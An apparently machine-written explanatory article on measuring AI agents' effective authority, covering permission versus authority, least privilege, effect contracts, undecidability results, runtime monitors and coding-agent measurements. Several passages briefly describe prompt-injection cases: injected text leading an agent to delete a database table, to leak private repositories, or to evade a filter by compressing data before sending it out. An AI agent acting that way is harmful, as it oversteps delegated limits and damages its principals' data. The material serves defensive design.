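# Measuring the effective authority of AI agents

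## Effective authority and how it differs from permission

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents write code, answer customers, move files and make payments, which gives them some power over other people's money, data or machines. An agent's effective authority is the set of outcomes it can bring about by any available route, together with the amount, duration and reversibility of each. An outcome here is a specified change or disclosure in the world, such as a payment or the deletion of a file, not the request that leads to it.

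Organisations usually describe an agent's power by the job it does or by its list of permissions. Either description can greatly understate what the agent could cause. Computer security researchers have worked on this gap since the 1970s, and AI agents widen it, partly because of how they work.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, which are operations that ordinary software can perform. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and inputs. The software around the model reads the call, runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or stops. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer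 specifies the operations and the model decides when and how to call them but never runs anything itself.

For example, an agent might handle refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model calls a tool that looks up the order, and the software returns the price and the delivery date. The model then calls the refund tool with the order number and an amount, and the software passes the request to a payment service, which returns a confirmation. Finally, the model calls a tool that emails the customer. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and a different message would have led to different calls.

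*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) argues that sixty years of access-control design rested on the assumption that trusted code fixes the set of requests a program will make. An agent instead composes its requests as it works, partly from text that strangers may have written. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that the plan is often incomplete when a person hands over the task, because the agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing some results. Whoever sets the agent's permissions therefore has to do so before its requests have been determined.

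### Permissions, credentials, approvals and delegation

A permission is a rule that lets an agent make a given kind of request to a given resource. The refund agent, for instance, may ask the payment service for a refund of $100 or less. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 article *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. An agent's nominal role is the job people say it does, with the limits they state for that job ("handles refunds up to $100"). A nominal role restrains the agent only if someone has also set permissions to match it.

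The credential is the password, key or token that the surrounding software sends with each request, and the service uses it to determine whose permissions to apply. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity to which a system grants access a principal, and treated it as the unit of accountability. If several programs share one credential and nothing else distinguishes them, the service treats them as a single principal. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do. An agent can have a tool even if the service refuses every call made with it.

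Some requests also need an approval, which Zhou and Zhang define as an explicit confirmation from a user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do.

Delegation means passing authority from a person or agent to another agent. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives the basic rule that a delegate may pass on all the authority it holds, but no more. This rule offers less protection than it seems to, because a delegate can combine authority it received from several people, and the combination may exceed what any of them meant to grant.

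### What one may request and what one can cause

The most useful distinction for measuring AI agents is between permission and authority, which Miller (2006) separates in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation on how programs can cooperate without having to trust one another. Authority is the ability to cause effects, either directly or through permitted dealings with others. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a system file and a program called Bob does not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes to the file whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file without having permission. That authority depends on which programs may send messages to each other and on how Alice behaves.

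The refund agent is in Bob's position whenever it emails a customer. It may not have permission to look up a card number, but it can ask the customer for one, and some customers will provide it.

A check of permissions alone can therefore give false comfort, and Miller works out what an analyst could calculate instead. Suppose the aim is to make sure that Bob can never reach some object, Carol. Listing Bob's current permissions is trivial, but it is unsafe, because the list will not reveal a route through Alice. Bob's eventual authority (EA) is the right quantity, but it is intractable, because it depends on what every program along the way will do. The practical course is to calculate a set that is certain to contain EA. One such set comes from the pattern of connections alone, on the assumption that every program will do anything its permissions allow. Miller calls this the topology-based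 bound (TA). It is easy to compute and safe, but so pessimistic that it condemns many harmless arrangements. A tighter set, the behaviour-based bound (BA), also uses what the analyst knows about how some of the programs behave. If Alice is a short program that ignores Bob's text and writes only the date, Bob's route is closed. The three sets nest:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Anything outside one of the larger sets is also outside EA, so a "no" from either bound is reliable. A "yes" means only "maybe".

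BA is much harder to use when the chain includes an AI agent. An analyst can read a short program and know what it will refuse, but can't do the same with a language model. Wei and Xiong note that the classical principles of access control assume somebody has specified the behaviour, whereas a model's behaviour is sampled. The analysis can still include the fixed software around the model, such as a payment service that rejects any refund above $100. But if Alice is a language model, it is safer to assume that Alice will do what Bob asks.

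Miller also points out that permission depends on the level at which one looks at a system, while authority does not. Wei and Xiong write that "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." The payment service has rules about card transactions. The shop's own software turns those into rules about refunds, and the agent's permission list might contain a single entry for the refund tool. The same money leaves the same account at every level. This is a good reason to count outcomes, since two agents from different vendors may have no permission names in common and still be able to make the same payments.

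Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-authored, later proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented calculus. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a security company, applies a similar idea to high-risk automated systems. It defines authority as a power that changes which outcomes are reachable, and distinguishes it from permission, possession of a credential and approval. Its examples show that a role's label can overstate or understate its authority. An "executor" may be unable to execute anything because another party can refuse. An "administrator" with no part in the normal workflow may be able to carry out the action alone by replacing a credential or updating the software.

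### Least privilege, and least of what

The standard advice on how much power to give a program is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in a 1975 article. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Security courses still teach the principle from the source, and *Principles*, a set of lecture slides (Levchenko, 2017), reproduces the page on which it appeared. The same page describes separation of privilege, the idea behind today's approval step. If a lock needs two keys, held by different people or programs, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it.

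Miller observes that "privilege" in the principle of least privilege could mean either permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. Miller prefers a principle of least authority, and illustrates it with the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score to one file. On the common desktop systems of 2006, it ran with all of its user's authority, so a corrupted copy could delete the user's files or search their email.

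The least authority a program needs depends on its design. Miller compares two Unix commands that copy a file. *cp* receives the names of two files as text and has to find and open them itself, so it needs authority over any file the user might name. When the user copies with *cat*, the shell opens the two files first and passes them to *cat*, which needs authority over only those two. The design of a refund tool matters in the same way. If the tool accepts any order number, the agent needs authority over every order in the shop, but if the software has already tied the tool to the order under discussion, the agent needs authority over only that order.

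The least privilege an agent needs is hard to determine because it depends on a plan the agent has yet to choose. Wei and Xiong describe drafting a report from approved records either by processing them locally or by sending them to a hosted analysis service. Permissions that exactly match the second plan would nominally satisfy least privilege but still be excessive, because the first plan doesn't disclose the records to anyone.

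### Two meanings of "effective authority"

Recent papers use "effective authority" for two different quantities. One is what a system can actually do, whatever its settings suggest. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures coding agents in this way, and Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish effective from nominal control.

In the other usage, effective authority is what policy allows an agent at a given moment, once all current conditions apply. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, has the agent's owner declare a ceiling, beneath which the authority in force (an "envelope" of limits) shrinks or recovers as the evidence for trusting the agent changes. Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owner evaluated under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions. Nobody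 has touched the model or its credentials, yet policy may now cut the agent back to smaller positions, or to recommendations only. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, a model for chains of agents that delegate to one another, write the same idea as a constraint:

E<sub>i</sub>(t) ⊆ D<sub>i</sub>

Here D<sub>i</sub> is the most that agent *i* has legitimately received, and E<sub>i</sub>(t) is what it may exercise at time *t*.

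Authority in the realised sense can exceed the permission list, as Bob's did, whereas authority in the policy sense can never exceed the grant. The two coincide only if every route to an outcome passes through a checkpoint that applies the policy. Khan and Syed state this condition, noting that their guarantees do not cover direct access to a tool that bypasses the enforcement point. From here on, "effective authority" means what an agent can in fact bring about, and what policy currently allows is a useful comparison.

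### Capability and autonomy

In discussions of AI, "capability" means skill, but in computer security it has also meant an unforgeable ticket that grants access, and writing about agents uses both senses. Skill is different from authority. A mediocre model with an administrator's password has far more authority over a database than a model that writes excellent database code but cannot reach it. Shajari also distinguishes skill from access, and adds that an agent may have both and still lack sufficient justification for acting. Skill can still affect authority, because some routes are open only to a skilled agent. Bucci notes documented cases in which agents found and exploited vulnerabilities to act beyond the scope that people had delegated to them. An estimate of effective authority therefore has to state the level of skill it assumes, at least for such routes.

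Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without being asked. An assistant that waits for an instruction before every step can have access to a company's entire payroll, while an agent that works on its own initiative may be able to read only one public web page. Autonomy affects how likely an agent is to use its authority and how soon anyone would notice, but it need not change which outcomes the agent can reach.

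### Five dimensions, and the refund agent

Two agents that can both issue refunds may differ greatly in what they could do with that power, and five dimensions account for most of the difference.

Scope covers which outcomes the agent can reach and how large each can be. Duration matters because access tends to last longer than it is needed. Bucci calls a delegation without an end date a standing grant, and describes credentials that continue to authorise actions after the task is over. The number of actions matters because a limit on each action, or on each agent, need not limit the total. Wei and Xiong give the simplest case, in which two agents, each allowed one purchase, make two. Spread covers what the agent can reach through other systems, agents and people, as Bob reached the file through Alice. Irreversibility covers effects that nobody can undo. Wei and Xiong observe that removing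 an agent's access to a record does not recall information the agent has already released. Even a successful reversal, according to Wu and colleagues, does not erase the fact that the change occurred.

The refund agent, an invented example, has a fixed setting on each dimension. All of its figures are illustrative.

| Dimension | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Issues refunds of up to $100 each without approval; reads customer records; emails customers |
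| Duration | Runs unattended for ten hours a night on a credential valid for 30 days |
| Number of actions | Issues up to 60 refunds an hour, with no total limit |
| Spread | Can start three helper agents with the same credential |
| Irreversibility | The shop can cancel a refund within two hours of issue |

At the permitted rate, this agent could issue 600 refunds of $100 in a night, a total of $60,000, not counting its helpers. If asked how much authority the agent has, the shop's manager would probably say "$100", the limit on one refund. That answer also leaves out the customer records and the emails.

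## What a static permission check shows and what it misses

A static permission check examines an agent's settings without running the agent. It is the natural first step in measuring authority because it takes little effort and puts nobody's money at risk. It produces a record of permitted requests, the kind of evidence behind the shop manager's answer of "$100".

### The permission inventory

The inventory starts with credentials. For each one, the analyst records which service accepts it, who else uses it and when it expires. Tokens usually carry scopes, which specify the kinds of request they cover, and a scope can be much broader than the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. Summarising the open issues of one repository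 takes two read-only tools, but if the user signs in with a classic GitHub token that has the "repo" scope, the assistant gains roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for every repository the user can access.

Tool definitions come next, although the permissions that matter may belong to a program behind the tool. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a separate program, the MCP server, offers tools and carries out the calls. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP database server typically logs in once and sends every query under the same account. The server's credential belongs in the inventory even if the agent never handles it.

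The analyst then looks for rights the agent inherits from a person. Microsoft (2026) notes in its guidance on least privilege for agents that teams consistently struggle to say whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated scope or both. Last, the analyst checks network access, since an agent that can run code and reach the internet can contact services that nobody gave it a tool for.

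Each entry should record more than which tool the agent has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may pass (a recipient, a path, an amount), how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. An entry that covers only the first level, such as "has the refund tool", leaves out the $100 limit on refunds.

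The entries do not simply add up, because services combine their rules in different ways. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, is a well-documented case. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a request within one account can rely on rules attached to the requester or on rules attached to the resource, and either is enough. A permissions boundary works the other way, so that the requester keeps only what both its own rules and the boundary allow. Organisation-wide policies narrow the result again, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. For an agent that has a boundary, belongs to an organisation and wants a resource with no rules of its own, the calculation is:

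Permitted = (own rules ∩ boundary ∩ organisation's policies) − explicit denials

Someone who reads only the agent's own policy may overestimate or underestimate what the agent can do. A permission boundary may block half of what the policy lists, while a rule on a storage folder may give the agent access even though the agent's policy never mentions that folder.

The refund agent's record is short. All its entries are illustrative.

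| Where the analyst looks | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Credential | One, valid for 30 days, which up to three helper agents share |
| Scopes | Refunds of up to $100 each without approval; reading customer records; emailing customers |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, email, start a helper |
| Inherited user rights | None |
| Network access | The services behind those tools |

Every entry is correct, and none of them mentions $60,000 a night.

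### Finding permissions nobody needs

The record is already useful for finding excess permissions. One way is to compare it with the agent's logs. Parkinson and colleagues would propose removing any standing permission that the agent doesn't use during a review window, as cloud providers' own tools already do. They cite a vendor's 2023 figure that identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. However, a review window can miss a rare but legitimate need, such as a year-end correction. An unused permission also counts in full towards effective authority until somebody removes it, because an agent that has never issued a refund at three in the morning can still do so.

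Another method compares the record with the code. Ma and colleagues did this for 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. They sorted the privileges in each server's setup instructions into three classes (reading, writing and administration), then did the same for the operations they could find in its source code. They flagged 207 servers (81.5%) because the instructions requested a higher class than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven servers requested root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those contained only commands that read or insert rows. One recommended a superuser account for reading three tables.

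These figures describe what developers recommend, which may differ from what users install. The comparison also excludes queries built only at run time, so some flagged servers may need more access than their code shows. *SkillScope* (2026) reports a much lower rate among agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a kind of task. It confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, just under 10%. The rates differ partly because *MAP* compares all the access a server's login grants with the access visible in its code, whereas *SkillScope* looks for individual excessive actions inside a skill.

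In regulated industries, excess permissions can be a failing even if no one has misused them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial pipeline in which an agent helped verify customers' identities. The agent's tools ran with broad service-account permissions because the access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. An audit found no abuse, but it did find that the agent could invoke capabilities beyond what any individual case required, and that no role justified them.

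### From permissions to effects

Removing excess makes the record shorter, but the entries that remain still describe requests. A permission to call an email tool covers a delivery notice to the customer and a customer list sent to a stranger. Wei and Xiong propose writing down consequences instead. Their unit is the effect, which has four parts:

e = (action, resource, recipients, magnitude)

An effect is roughly an outcome with its recipient and amount. For the refund agent, one effect would be paying the customer up to $100 from the shop's account.

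In their model, a grant is the authority somebody issues before the work starts. It names an issuer, a subject, a task and a set C of allowed effects. It also lists obligations (for example, that a manager has approved the text), rules about which sources may settle which open details, and conditions of validity, including time, budget, number of uses and depth of delegation. A version number lets the issuer replace the grant. Rewriting the refund agent's permissions in this form shows that they include an expiry date but no budget.

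To connect grants with tool calls, Wei and Xiong give each call c an effect contract κ(c), a certified list of everything the call might cause, including effects on third parties. The list may be too long but must never be too short:

Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c)

A checkpoint allows a call only if its contract κ(c) contains no effects outside C, the set the grant allows, and the grant's other conditions hold. Suppose the grant allows the agent to disclose a summary to Alice, and a document the agent reads contains the line "also copy Bob". If the model follows that instruction, the resulting call's contract includes a disclosure to Bob, which is outside C, so the checkpoint blocks the call regardless of why the model made it. If the email service can't certify effects by recipient, the contract must cover sending mail in general. That is also broader than C allows, so the checkpoint blocks even the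 message to Alice.

Counting effects also gives a measure of excess for each task. Wei and Xiong's Authority Footprint Ratio is the share of granted effects that the agent used. Their Over-grant Index compares the grant with E<sub>min</sub>, the smallest set of effects that would have sufficed:

Over-grant Index = |C − E<sub>min</sub>| / |C ∪ E<sub>min</sub>|

Say the refund agent's grant allows three effects (refund, read records, email) and a customer only asks where a parcel is. The agent reads and emails, so the ratio is 2/3 and the index is 1/3. Both numbers depend on how the analyst counts effects. If each customer's record counts as a separate effect, the ratio for the same task in a large shop falls almost to zero. Both also give a trivial effect the same weight as a ruinous one, so they are better for comparing versions of one grant than for comparing different agents.

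Under this proposal, the hard part is writing accurate contracts. Wei and Xiong concede that contracts for outside services are assembled from manifests, code analysis and observation, not proven correct, and they have not measured the scheme in operation. If a contract omits an effect, the scheme gives no warning. Even so, a rough list of what an agent's actions can cause is more informative than an exact list of the interfaces it can call.

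### Other routes, combinations and old rights

Even a good description of each permitted call can miss an outcome that the agent reaches by another path. Ma and colleagues built an example with a server that produced reports from a database. Its role was nominally read-only, but its login had administrative rights. When they placed adversarial text in the agent's context, the workflow selected an administrative command, and the database deleted a table of user names and email addresses. The audit log recorded the deletion as an authorised operation. An inventory of the agent's tools would have listed a reporting tool but missed the login's administrative rights, which made the deletion possible. Parkinson and colleagues identify other hidden routes, including tokens that tool servers retain and credentials embedded in tools.

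Permitted actions can also combine to cause a leak that a static check misses. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes an agent that reads sensitive data, compresses it so that a filter no longer recognises it, and sends it out through a general network tool. Each tool is authorised separately, and no line in the record corresponds to the leak. Researchers reported the same weakness in the GitHub assistant, where a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer the agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing the contents. Microsoft makes the same point about office systems, where an agent with access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system considered separately. Experiments on such combinations belong with tracing authority through other systems.

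The record also doesn't show why a permission was granted. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it wider access than intended. Temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that many MCP servers check authorisation once, store the result and reuse it for later calls, whichever agent makes them. The stored authorisation may still work after the original agent and the reason for its permission are gone.

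### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no method can follow, for every system, all the ways permissions could change. A more thorough analysis therefore can't always close these gaps.

The model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program), a column for each object (such as a file) and a list of rights in each cell. A command tests whether certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that did not have it, and the system is safe for that right if it cannot leak.

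Tripunitara and Li give a small example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file that nobody can read. The right "own" leaks immediately, because Alice can create a new file and own that too. The right "read" is safe forever, because the only command that grants it requires someone who already has it, and no one does. An analyst can work out both results by reading the rules.

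The general question is harder because the table can imitate a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Harrison and colleagues represented each tape cell as a subject, used "own" to link each subject to the next, and recorded the symbols and the machine's current state as further rights. They then wrote commands that reproduced the machine's moves and added subjects to extend the tape. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether that will happen (the halting problem), so no procedure can determine for every system whether a right will leak. The rules alone create this difficulty, even if the software is predictable.

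Harrison and colleagues wrote that their undecidability result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who only had to consider restricted or individual cases. They proved that the question is decidable if each command performs a single operation, although they admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired an error in that proof. They also corrected the treatment of leaks to one particular object, but the undecidability result stands.

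If commands can't create new subjects or objects, safety is also decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Other restrictions can make safety much faster to decide. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which deciding safety takes time proportional to the system's size.

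The rules for creating and passing on authority therefore matter a great deal for AI agents. The refund agent can start three helpers with its own credential and can't issue new rights, so an analyst can list every case. An agent that may create accounts, write access rules and start further agents without limit is much closer to the general problem.

### Whether anyone can verify an arbitrary agent

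Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, aim a similar argument at the agent itself. Their safety property is that an agent will never generate a sequence of actions that violates its permission set, whatever input it receives. They prove by contradiction that no static verifier can decide this for every agent:

1. Suppose a perfect verifier V exists.
2. Take any Turing machine M and any input w. Build an agent whose instructions tell it to ignore all outside requests, simulate M on w, and carry out the forbidden action DELETE_ROOT if and only if M halts.
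3. Submit the agent to V. If V returns "unsafe", M halts on w. If V returns "safe", M never halts.
4. V would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So V does not exist.

The reasoning holds for agents that have unlimited memory and time and follow their instructions without error. A real agent that runs for ten hours on a finite machine is a finite process, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle. In practice, there are far too many possible inputs to check.

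A more important weakness is that the property concerns what the agent attempts. If the operating system refuses the forbidden action DELETE_ROOT, the directory survives whether or not M halts, and the analyst can conclude this without knowing anything about M. The theorem rules out perfectly predicting the agent's requests, but measuring effective authority requires a list of outcomes.

The theorem also allows a verifier whose only errors are overestimates. Such a verifier could report "may delete the root directory" for every agent that has permission to do so. It would be wrong about agents whose machine never halts, but it would never miss an agent that would delete the directory. Miller's bounds and Wei and Xiong's effect contracts are safe overestimates of this kind. However, overestimates produce false alarms, and one that flags every agent in the company is useless for telling which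 agents are dangerous.

Shi and colleagues extend the argument to checks that look at the agent's current context before each action. They argue that a harmless command that lists files may precede one that erases the disk, and that predicting the second would require simulating the agent's whole future. But a check can block the erasing command when it arrives, without predicting it. Their email example is more troubling, because an agent with permission to read a mailbox may summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, and the request can look the same in both cases. The permission is too coarse to separate the two outcomes, and this would remain true even if the halting problem were solvable.

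### What analysts can still establish

Restricting the agent makes exact answers possible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites work by Melo and colleagues on architectures that take fixed-length inputs and can be evaluated exactly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, finds that static methods can give sound guarantees before deployment, but only for finite workflows specified in advance. That includes a refund process with six fixed steps but excludes an agent that chooses its own steps, although the payment service the agent calls may qualify.

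A monitor that enforces rules as an agent acts watches one run and has to stop it before a violation. Because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, it can enforce some rules that no static analysis could decide. But it can only enforce rules whose violations show up at some definite point in a run, a limit that *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* attributes to Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider. For example, it can enforce "Never pay more than $100 at once" but not "Eventually reply to every customer", because at any moment the reply might still come.

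Ma and colleagues built a monitor for the reporting server that deleted a table. It runs on the host machine, outside the server, identifies which program is sending a query and blocks any operation above that program's assigned class. The monitor stopped the deletion even though the login still allowed it. The team tested the monitor with 123 working servers, and it added an average of 28 microseconds to a query and cut median throughput by 13.6%. It can't tell a proper read from an improper one, since both belong to the same class. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a similar limit across runtime monitors, whose guarantees cover one step or a short sequence of steps.

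If every route to an outcome passes a working monitor, the analyst can remove that outcome from the estimate without predicting what the model will try. This condition is hard to meet. When it fails, the usual reason is that the hidden credentials described above give the agent a route around the monitor.

### Scoring the code around an agent

Static analysis can also cover more than permissions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored agents' orchestration code, the software that connects the model to tools, other agents and users. They wanted to assess many agents at low cost and without the risk of running them. Their pilot used ten applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated five attributes of each application on a three-level scale, largely by looking for particular settings. One setting determines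 whether the agent can execute code, another whether that code runs inside a container that shields the host machine, and a third when the agent waits for human input (always, only at termination, or never).

The table gives the two ends of each scale, the number of applications at the high end, and the agreement between raters before they reached a consensus. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

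| Attribute | Least autonomy | Most autonomy | Applications rated most autonomous | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs arbitrary code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Internet and the host machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults a person | Never consults a person | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
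| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but agreement was by far the lowest for actions, the attribute closest to authority. They explain that developers can add custom tools or a second framework, so the settings a rater knows to look for may not control everything the agent can do. The environment was also hard to rate because an agent in a container may still reach other systems through their interfaces.

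Cihon and colleagues also note that code inspection can't capture behaviour that emerges only in use, how an agent adjusts to what users say, its dependence on outside data and networks, or how its actions change its surroundings over time. Human involvement is difficult to assess even when the setting is clear. An application may consult a person through one agent while several others work without supervision, and a rater can't tell from the code whether that person understands what they are approving.

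The scores are most useful for sorting a large collection of agents into those that deserve a closer look and those that probably don't. They don't estimate what an agent could cause, because the three levels leave out amounts. The refund agent, with its fixed set of tools, would get the middle rating for actions, and would keep it if the shop raised the refund limit from $100 to $10,000.

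## Finding which outcomes an agent can bring about, alone or with approval

Cihon and colleagues rated agents by the settings in their code. An analyst can also start from outcomes, by listing events that would matter and working out for each one whether the agent could bring it about and who else would have to take part. The other participants matter because an agent that can delete a database on its own has much more power than one that needs a manager's approval, even if both have the same tool.

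Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a method, AuthorityLens, and applied it to three coding agents in September 2026. AuthorityLens is the most direct attempt so far to measure the scope of an agent's effective authority.

### From a list of outcomes to groups of participants

The analyst first lists outcomes, specifying for each a target, the starting conditions and a strict test of completion. Deploying an application counts as complete only if the running application changes, so updating the code in its repository is not enough. Replacing a credential requires activating the new one and retiring the old one.

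Next, the analyst chooses one configuration (the settings and rules in force) to measure. A product that can run with or without approvals has at least two configurations, and the analyst must measure each separately. An agent may start helpers, so the set of running agents can change while the configuration stays the same. The analyst therefore considers every situation the configuration allows.

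The third step is to find every minimal sufficient group for each outcome. A group of people and agents is sufficient if its members can bring about the outcome without anyone else. It is minimal if removing any one member would make it insufficient. An outcome may have several such groups, or none.

Only people and agents who contribute to the outcome itself count as participants. If the outcome is a payment, a manager who has to approve it is a participant, but someone who set up a login months ago is not, because that login is part of the starting conditions.

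Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with three versions of a bank, in which the outcome is compensation reaching a client's account. In system A, the case handler has no access to payments, so no group can bring the outcome about. In system B, the handler can pay directly and is therefore a sufficient group alone. In system C, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so together they form the only minimal group. The bank gains a new power in B and keeps it in C, where using it requires a second participant.

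### Three measures

The last step is to compute three numbers from the groups. Let *n* be the number of listed outcomes and *R* the set of outcomes that have at least one sufficient group. The first number is the share of outcomes within reach:

v = |R| / n

For each outcome *x* in *R*, let m(x) be the size of its smallest group. The average number of participants required is:

m̄ = (sum of m(x) over all x in R) / |R|

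The third number describes one participant, *p*. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal group for *x* that includes *p*. The participant's authority is the mean of one over that size:

a(p) = (1/n) × (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all n outcomes)

A participant therefore scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal group. Chen and colleagues call the three measures System Authority, Authority Separation and Principal Authority. With the payment as the only listed outcome, the bank's results are:

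| System | Minimal sufficient groups | v | m̄ | Handler's authority | Reviewer's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No reviewer |
| B | {handler} | 1 | 1 | 1 | No reviewer |
| C | {handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The score uses a participant's smallest group, not the average over all its groups, because gaining an extra route with more supervision doesn't reduce what the participant can already do. Suppose a participant can bring about an outcome with one other person and then gains a second route that needs two others. An average would fall from 1/2 to 5/12, the mean of 1/2 and 1/3, even though the participant can still use the first route.

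These scores aren't shares of a fixed total, and a positive score doesn't mean that the participant is indispensable. If A can bring about an outcome alone, and B and C can do so together, A scores 1 and B and C score 1/2 each, even though A needs neither of them. Only someone who belongs to every minimal group can prevent an outcome by refusing to take part, so an analyst who wants to know whether a reviewer can stop something has to look at the groups as well as the scores.

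The refund agent shows the arithmetic on a longer list. Suppose the shop also lets a manager approve refunds above $100, and the analyst lists four outcomes, all illustrative:

| Outcome | Minimal sufficient groups |
|---|---|
| A customer receives $100 | {agent} |
| A customer receives $500 | {agent, manager} |
| One customer receives another customer's record | {agent} |
| A customer's record is gone from the database | None, as the agent can only read records |

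The agent can bring about three of the four outcomes, alone or with approval, so v is 0.75. These three need (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33 participants on average. The agent's authority is (1 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 0.625, and the manager's is (1/2)/4 = 0.125.

### What three coding agents can reach

Chen and colleagues studied OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, three agents that write and run software on a user's computer. Their list has 599 outcomes, ranging from reading a protected file to stopping a cloud server. They examined 13 configurations, which gave them 7,787 outcome-configuration pairs to judge.

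The researchers inspected the source code of specific versions of each product and ran tests in simulated environments with synthetic data and credentials. For each reachable outcome, they recorded a successful run and an argument that no smaller group could bring it about. For the other outcomes, they recorded what blocked each known route. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the results show what can happen with approval but don't measure how often reviewers give it.

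The table sorts the 599 outcomes by the size of the smallest sufficient group. "Assistant" means the main agent in each product.

| Configuration | One participant | Two | Three | Out of reach | Average required | Assistant's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
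| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 | 0.121 |
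| Gemini Plan, model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 | 0.071 |

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a boundary that limits what its commands can touch. In Ask mode, it asks the user before going beyond the sandbox, and in Auto mode it asks a second model, called the Guardian. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approvals. Its name suggests that the assistant can do far more, but the system as a whole gains only two outcomes, going from 597 to 599. What changes is who has to take part. With approvals, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 597 outcomes alone (53%) and needs a reviewer for the other 279. With Full Access, it can bring about every outcome alone. Its authority with approvals is:

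(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

With Full Access it is 1. A company that looked only at reach would conclude that the two settings are nearly equivalent.

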